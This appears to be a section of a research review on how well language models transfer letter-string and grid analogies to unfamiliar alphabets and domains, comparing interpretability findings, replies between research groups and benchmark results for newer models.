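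The best head scored .75 for verbal concepts such as "opposite" and "category", but no head scored above .16 for "previous" and "next". The prompts for these two concepts included familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and strings in which the answer was the nearest letter or word before or after a star. The larger model solved 98 percent of the list problems and 62 percent of the star problems, so it could often find a neighbour without a shared representation of "next".

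Opiełka and colleagues then gave the larger model letter-string puzzles based on Lewis and Mitchell's, with 20 prompts per alphabet. It got 35 percent right in the ordinary alphabet, 10 percent after they moved two letters, none after they moved 10 or 20, and 15 percent with symbols. The model did not use the same representation of "next" in these puzzles as in the familiar lists or the star problems, which the researchers link to the poor transfer.

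The missing representation of "next" and the failures occurred together, but the researchers did not show that one caused the other. They also note that their method detects only linear representations, roughly those that appear as consistent directions in the vectors, and that a model could store "next" in a more complicated way. Their results come from Llama, which had trouble even naming neighbours in the symbol list, and may not apply to Claude or GPT-4o.

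Their own follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), weakens the link. They studied seven verbal concepts, not including "previous" and "next", in four Llama and Qwen models. They used activation patching, which takes an attention head's output from a normal prompt and inserts it into a scrambled one. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head helps to produce it. These heads were almost entirely different from those that represented a concept consistently. Among the top 20 heads of each kind, zero to four overlapped, depending on the model. If models succeed without relying mainly on consistent representations, the lack of one for "next" may not be why they fail.

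Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable view of models' abilities. Webb, who led the 2023 GPT-3 study, co-wrote the paper. The main task used strings of arbitrary word fragments that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", for example, the model should complete "ks ixe" with "ks". Llama-3.1 70B got 95 percent right after two examples.

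To find out how, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same fragment played role A in one and role B in the other. They copied the output of individual attention heads from one prompt to the other and checked whether the answer changed to match the new role. They identified three stages. Early heads label each fragment by its role, middle heads predict which role comes next, and late heads retrieve the fragment that has that role. When the researchers switched off the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were off.

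These findings can be reconciled with the children's study because ABA and ABB are rules about sameness, which don't require an ordered list. The repetition rules in the Rule Check Task don't require one either, and the models kept those rules in every alphabet. Yang and colleagues found a similar three-stage process for letter-string analogies, possibly with different heads, but those puzzles used the ordinary alphabet. They also found that the early and middle heads retained some information about the particular fragments, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

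Wessel (2026) applied the same method to smaller models in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* and directly compared successor and predecessor puzzles, again in the ordinary alphabet. With two examples, Gemma 2-2B solved 89 percent of successor puzzles but only 17.6 percent of predecessor puzzles. Llama 3.1-8B solved 98.4 and 64.4 percent, respectively. With ten examples, Gemma's predecessor score rose to 76.4 percent and Llama's to 100. In the study with children, each puzzle came with only one example of its own. Wessel's predecessor rule changed the first letter and the successor rule changed the last, as in item 5, so position may explain part of the difference.

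The extra examples seem to strengthen an existing process. On the ABA task, Gemma got 17 percent right after one example. When Wessel inserted the outputs of the relevant heads from a ten-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88 percent. She did not repeat this test on letter strings.

Models can also build some structure from a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models name the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". As the prompt included more examples, the models' internal representations of the words became more consistent, and interventions showed that the models used these representations to answer. This is evidence against a general inability to form representations from a prompt, but the words were already familiar, unlike the order of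 the symbols in the analogy task.

Training data may explain why models learn a general rule in some cases but not others. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a model represented the roles abstractly, they replaced its internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to match. The answer switched 98 percent of the time when any item could play either role in training, but almost never when each item always played the same role, even though the models still solved familiar problems. Changing the models' architecture made little difference.

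Models trained on fixed roles with a vocabulary of only 100 items also failed when Li and Webb reversed those roles, while models with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. The alphabet is an extreme case of a small set in a fixed order, since text almost always lists its letters the same way. A model trained on such text may have little need to learn "next" separately from the alphabet. Applying the finding to alphabets is speculative, because Li and Webb did not test rules about order.

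## What the failure shows: replies and newer models, 2025 and 2026

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the LLMs they tested "still struggle with robust human-like analogical transfer". They say their results add to the evidence that "questions whether reasoning actually occurs in these LLMs", and they agree with Doumas and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that only humans can transfer analogies robustly. They also ask, but don't answer, whether generalizing to unfamiliar domains is what separates human general intelligence from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

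The scores support the conclusion about the four models, at least for this symbol list and for answers given without any working. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot reason, because GPT-4o and Claude still solved nearly half of the symbol puzzles, and all four models could apply the repetition rules in every alphabet. Memory of old puzzles is unlikely to explain those successes. Results from four models from 2024 also cannot establish the limits of AI in general.

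### Counting places in a list

Webb, Holyoak and Lu offer the main rival explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They were replying to the earlier studies with reordered alphabets, before the journal version of the study with children came out. They argue that such puzzles require the solver to reason by analogy and also to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. The second skill involves counting places in a list, which language models were known to do badly. On this view, counting is an auxiliary task demand, a skill that a test requires besides the one its designers want to measure.

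Developmental psychologists often face this problem. Jean Piaget concluded that babies younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Later researchers argued that the babies may understand this but forget to search or lack the coordination to do it. Mitchell uses this example herself in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. So both sides accept that a low score can hide an ability, but they disagree about whether that happened with the letter strings.

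Webb, Holyoak and Lu used Hodel and West's alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If x y l k changes to x y l w, for example, then t n j r should change to t n j q. They recruited 99 people to solve problems with a step of one letter and 97 others to solve problems with a step of two. Each person solved six problems.

GPT-4 got 21.7 percent right, far below the human participants. The researchers then tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They did not tell it to use code or hint that positions mattered, but it often wrote a program to look up each letter's position. If positions are counted from 1, the example above becomes 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, and t n j r becomes 9 10 11 12. GPT-4 then only had to add one to the last number and look up the thirteenth letter, which is q.

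With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, with no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.92). When the researchers told the same version not to use code, it got 22.5 percent right, so the improvement depended on the code. Chain of thought helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did much worse than both people and the version with code.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the new alphabet, with intervals ranging from two places back to two places forward. GPT-4 was right 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random within that range.

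The evidence for human-level performance is less precise than the evidence for the improvement. According to the preprint, GPT-4 was given 600 problems without code but only 120 with it. A sample of 120 has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so a modest gap between GPT-4 and people could remain. The researchers also graded the version with code by hand, and when it gave no definite answer, they asked again until it did. These limitations could not plausibly account for the whole improvement.

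### Whether the list is part of the puzzle

Stevenson and colleagues answer that GPT-4 solved these puzzles only by writing code, which is "very different from how children solve such problems". Webb, Holyoak and Lu concede that people do not need code to count items in a list. But they point out that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones, which is a basic use of analogy. GPT-4 turned a puzzle about a strange alphabet into one about numbers without being told to. They also deny that LLMs generally need code for unfamiliar analogies, since GPT-3 had solved number grids they had newly invented without it.

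The point about children is a good reason to say that GPT-4's method was not human-like, but a poor reason to say that it was not reasoning, because a solver can reason with a tool. The study recorded the children's answers but not their steps, so nobody knows exactly how they used the list. Some may have recited it or run a finger along it.

The reply by Webb and colleagues has a different weakness, because finding neighbours in the list is part of the puzzle. To see that `^` changes to `!` because `!` comes just before it, a solver has to find a relation, which is the first step in any analogy. A solver can recall the order of the ordinary alphabet but has to get the order of a new one from the list, and this is exactly what the far-transfer puzzles add. Once a program has replaced the letters with their positions, the remaining puzzle is about ordinary numbers. GPT-4's success with code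 therefore shows that it could find and apply a rule in a familiar format, but not that it could carry the idea of "next" over to a new list unaided.

"Counting" is also an imprecise name for the difficulty. Finding the next item in a list doesn't require counting, and GPT-4 almost always found it when Lewis and Mitchell asked, but it failed when asked how far apart two given letters were. Claude showed a similar split in the study with children. Both models seem to have had trouble working out an unstated relation from a list.

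In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, the GPT models did worse with symbol alphabets of 10 or 15 items than with reordered alphabets of 26. This is further evidence against the idea that the models simply struggle to count, because the shorter lists should have been easier if counting had been the main obstacle.

*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of work in cognitive science and language processing, also treats the failures on new alphabets as failures of analogical reasoning. It attributes them to problems with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation (changing how one describes a thing so that it can be compared with another).

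Models did better at far transfer when no unfamiliar order was involved. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) asked people and LLMs to carry information from words to symbols. In one puzzle, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The solver must infer that the number of symbols is the number of legs and that asterisks stand for mammals, so "human" gets two asterisks.

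The best model matched people in every condition and beat them on the puzzles that combined features, where people did worst. In a second experiment, based on relations between words, irrelevant examples and changes in the order of the examples hurt the models' performance more than people's. Musker and colleagues conclude that LLMs can reach human-level performance on such analogies, but probably in a different way than people do. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2024 could do at least some far transfer.

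### Limits of the comparison

The limit of 10 tokens per answer probably matters most. The models had to answer immediately, while the children could work through several steps in their heads before typing. GPT-4's improvement with chain of thought suggests that the models would have scored higher if they could have written out their reasoning, though perhaps not as high as adults. Stevenson and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. The reported scores therefore measure first attempts and may be well below what models could achieve with more time.

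Using a single symbol list matters almost as much, since Claude did much better with the symbols in Unicode order. Lewis and Mitchell averaged over several alphabets, so their results depend less on any one order. With only one list, readers can't tell how typical the models' symbol scores are.

All the children came from one Montessori school. Pupils elsewhere might score higher or lower and might not transfer as evenly. The alphabets also always came in the same order, so everyone had practice before reaching the symbols.

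### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the children's puzzles on reasoning models or on any model released in 2025 or 2026, so how a current model would score on the symbol list is unknown. Mitchell's publication list includes newer work on other puzzles but no repeat of this study. A May 2026 review, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's GPT results for its account of letter strings.

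*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, 2025) tested two early reasoning models on another kind of abstract puzzle, a text version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a grid by finding its pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6 percent right on the standard problems but 17.0 percent on a version with longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the grid contained. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6 to 23.2 percent. o3-mini's score dropped even though it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning on the harder version. But that version changed several things at once, and larger grids with noisy information are harder than a familiar grid with new symbols.

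Most of the other tests use the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. AI systems have become much better at ARC. Mitchell reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on 100 ARC puzzles that Chollet had designed for testing commercial models, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

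Mitchell and seven co-authors then tested whether models solve such puzzles for the right reasons. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), they gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 a simpler set of puzzles, each built around one basic concept such as "inside and outside", and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, which people never saw. The models did much worse when given the puzzles as images, but they sometimes stated the right rule and got only a detail wrong, such as the size of the grid. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at abstraction than it is.

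A newer benchmark tests whether a model that has found a rule can use it in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took 400 public ARC puzzles and set five further tasks for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

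GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 percent of the original puzzles. They completed all five further tasks for 47, 58 and 38 percent of them. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, did so for 39 and 21 percent. On 50 newly written puzzles, all five models scored between 1 and 8 percent on this combined measure.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver that was right 85 percent of the time on each of five unrelated tasks would complete all five only 44 percent of the time. The researchers also estimated that the new puzzles were harder than most of the old ones, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. No group of people took the five tasks, so the study cannot show that people would do better.

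Beger and colleagues' more telling result comes from cases in which a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle's rule but then failed another task on the same puzzle. On the public puzzles, only 21 percent of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so the models had usually broken a rule they had stated correctly elsewhere. This resembles Claude's difficulty with the symbols.

In *ARCANA* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and Wang designed the test closest in spirit to far transfer, a set of 200 grid puzzles based on real objects and events. In one, blue cells stand for cold water, red cells for hot water and teal cells for ice. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the total number of cells stays the same. Eighty undergraduates attempted the puzzles, with at least six assigned to each. The table gives the share of correct answers, first with small slips counted as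 errors and then with them forgiven.

| Solver | Slips counted as errors | Slips forgiven |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 58% | 69% |
| GPT 5.2 | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 9% |

People still scored higher than the models, even though they had only one attempt at each puzzle, while a puzzle counted as solved if any of a model's 12 attempts succeeded. Their lead over GPT 5.2 was about 10 points under strict scoring, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17. One of the researchers graded every answer by hand, which leaves room for bias. The researchers also left each model at its default reasoning setting, which may partly explain Claude's very low score.

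These tests suggest that models from 2025 and early 2026 still generalized less reliably than one would expect from their scores on familiar benchmarks. The tests are indirect evidence about the letter strings, because solving grids takes spatial skills that working with a list of symbols does not. All the tested models also have successors now.

### The researchers' later statements

In the University of Amsterdam press release of December 2025, Stevenson said that AI models "lack this abstract insight", meaning the understanding that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that they mainly recognize patterns in situations they already know. She did not limit these remarks to the four models in the study, although the study offers no evidence about any others. The release itself is more careful about the future and calls flexible transfer a hallmark of human intelligence "at least for now".

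In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said that dealing with novelty requires something like a model of the world, and that analogy is "very much part of that". She did not think LLMs had this capacity yet. But she also said that human intelligence is not all that general, and that its generality comes more from living among others than from individual ability. That fits awkwardly with the study's suggestion that generalization may be what sets human intelligence apart, since each child worked alone.

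In *Jagged Intelligence*, a summer 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell acknowledged that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She argued that they nonetheless "struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data". The title refers to their uneven abilities. A model may do brilliantly on one task and fail on a similar one, which is unusual in people. She discussed AI-assisted mathematics again in August, in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and described AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means.

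Three months later, AI produced a much larger result in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

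No earlier proof existed for Claude to recall, so it is no longer reasonable to say that AI in general only recognizes patterns in familiar situations. The broad claim that generalization separates human from artificial intelligence is also hard to defend. Mitchell's claim about unevenness fits the proof better. Claude had an expert's help and was working in mathematics, which has a large written literature. Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead of him near the end. The models in the children's study, by contrast, worked with an unfamiliar list and had only 10 tokens.
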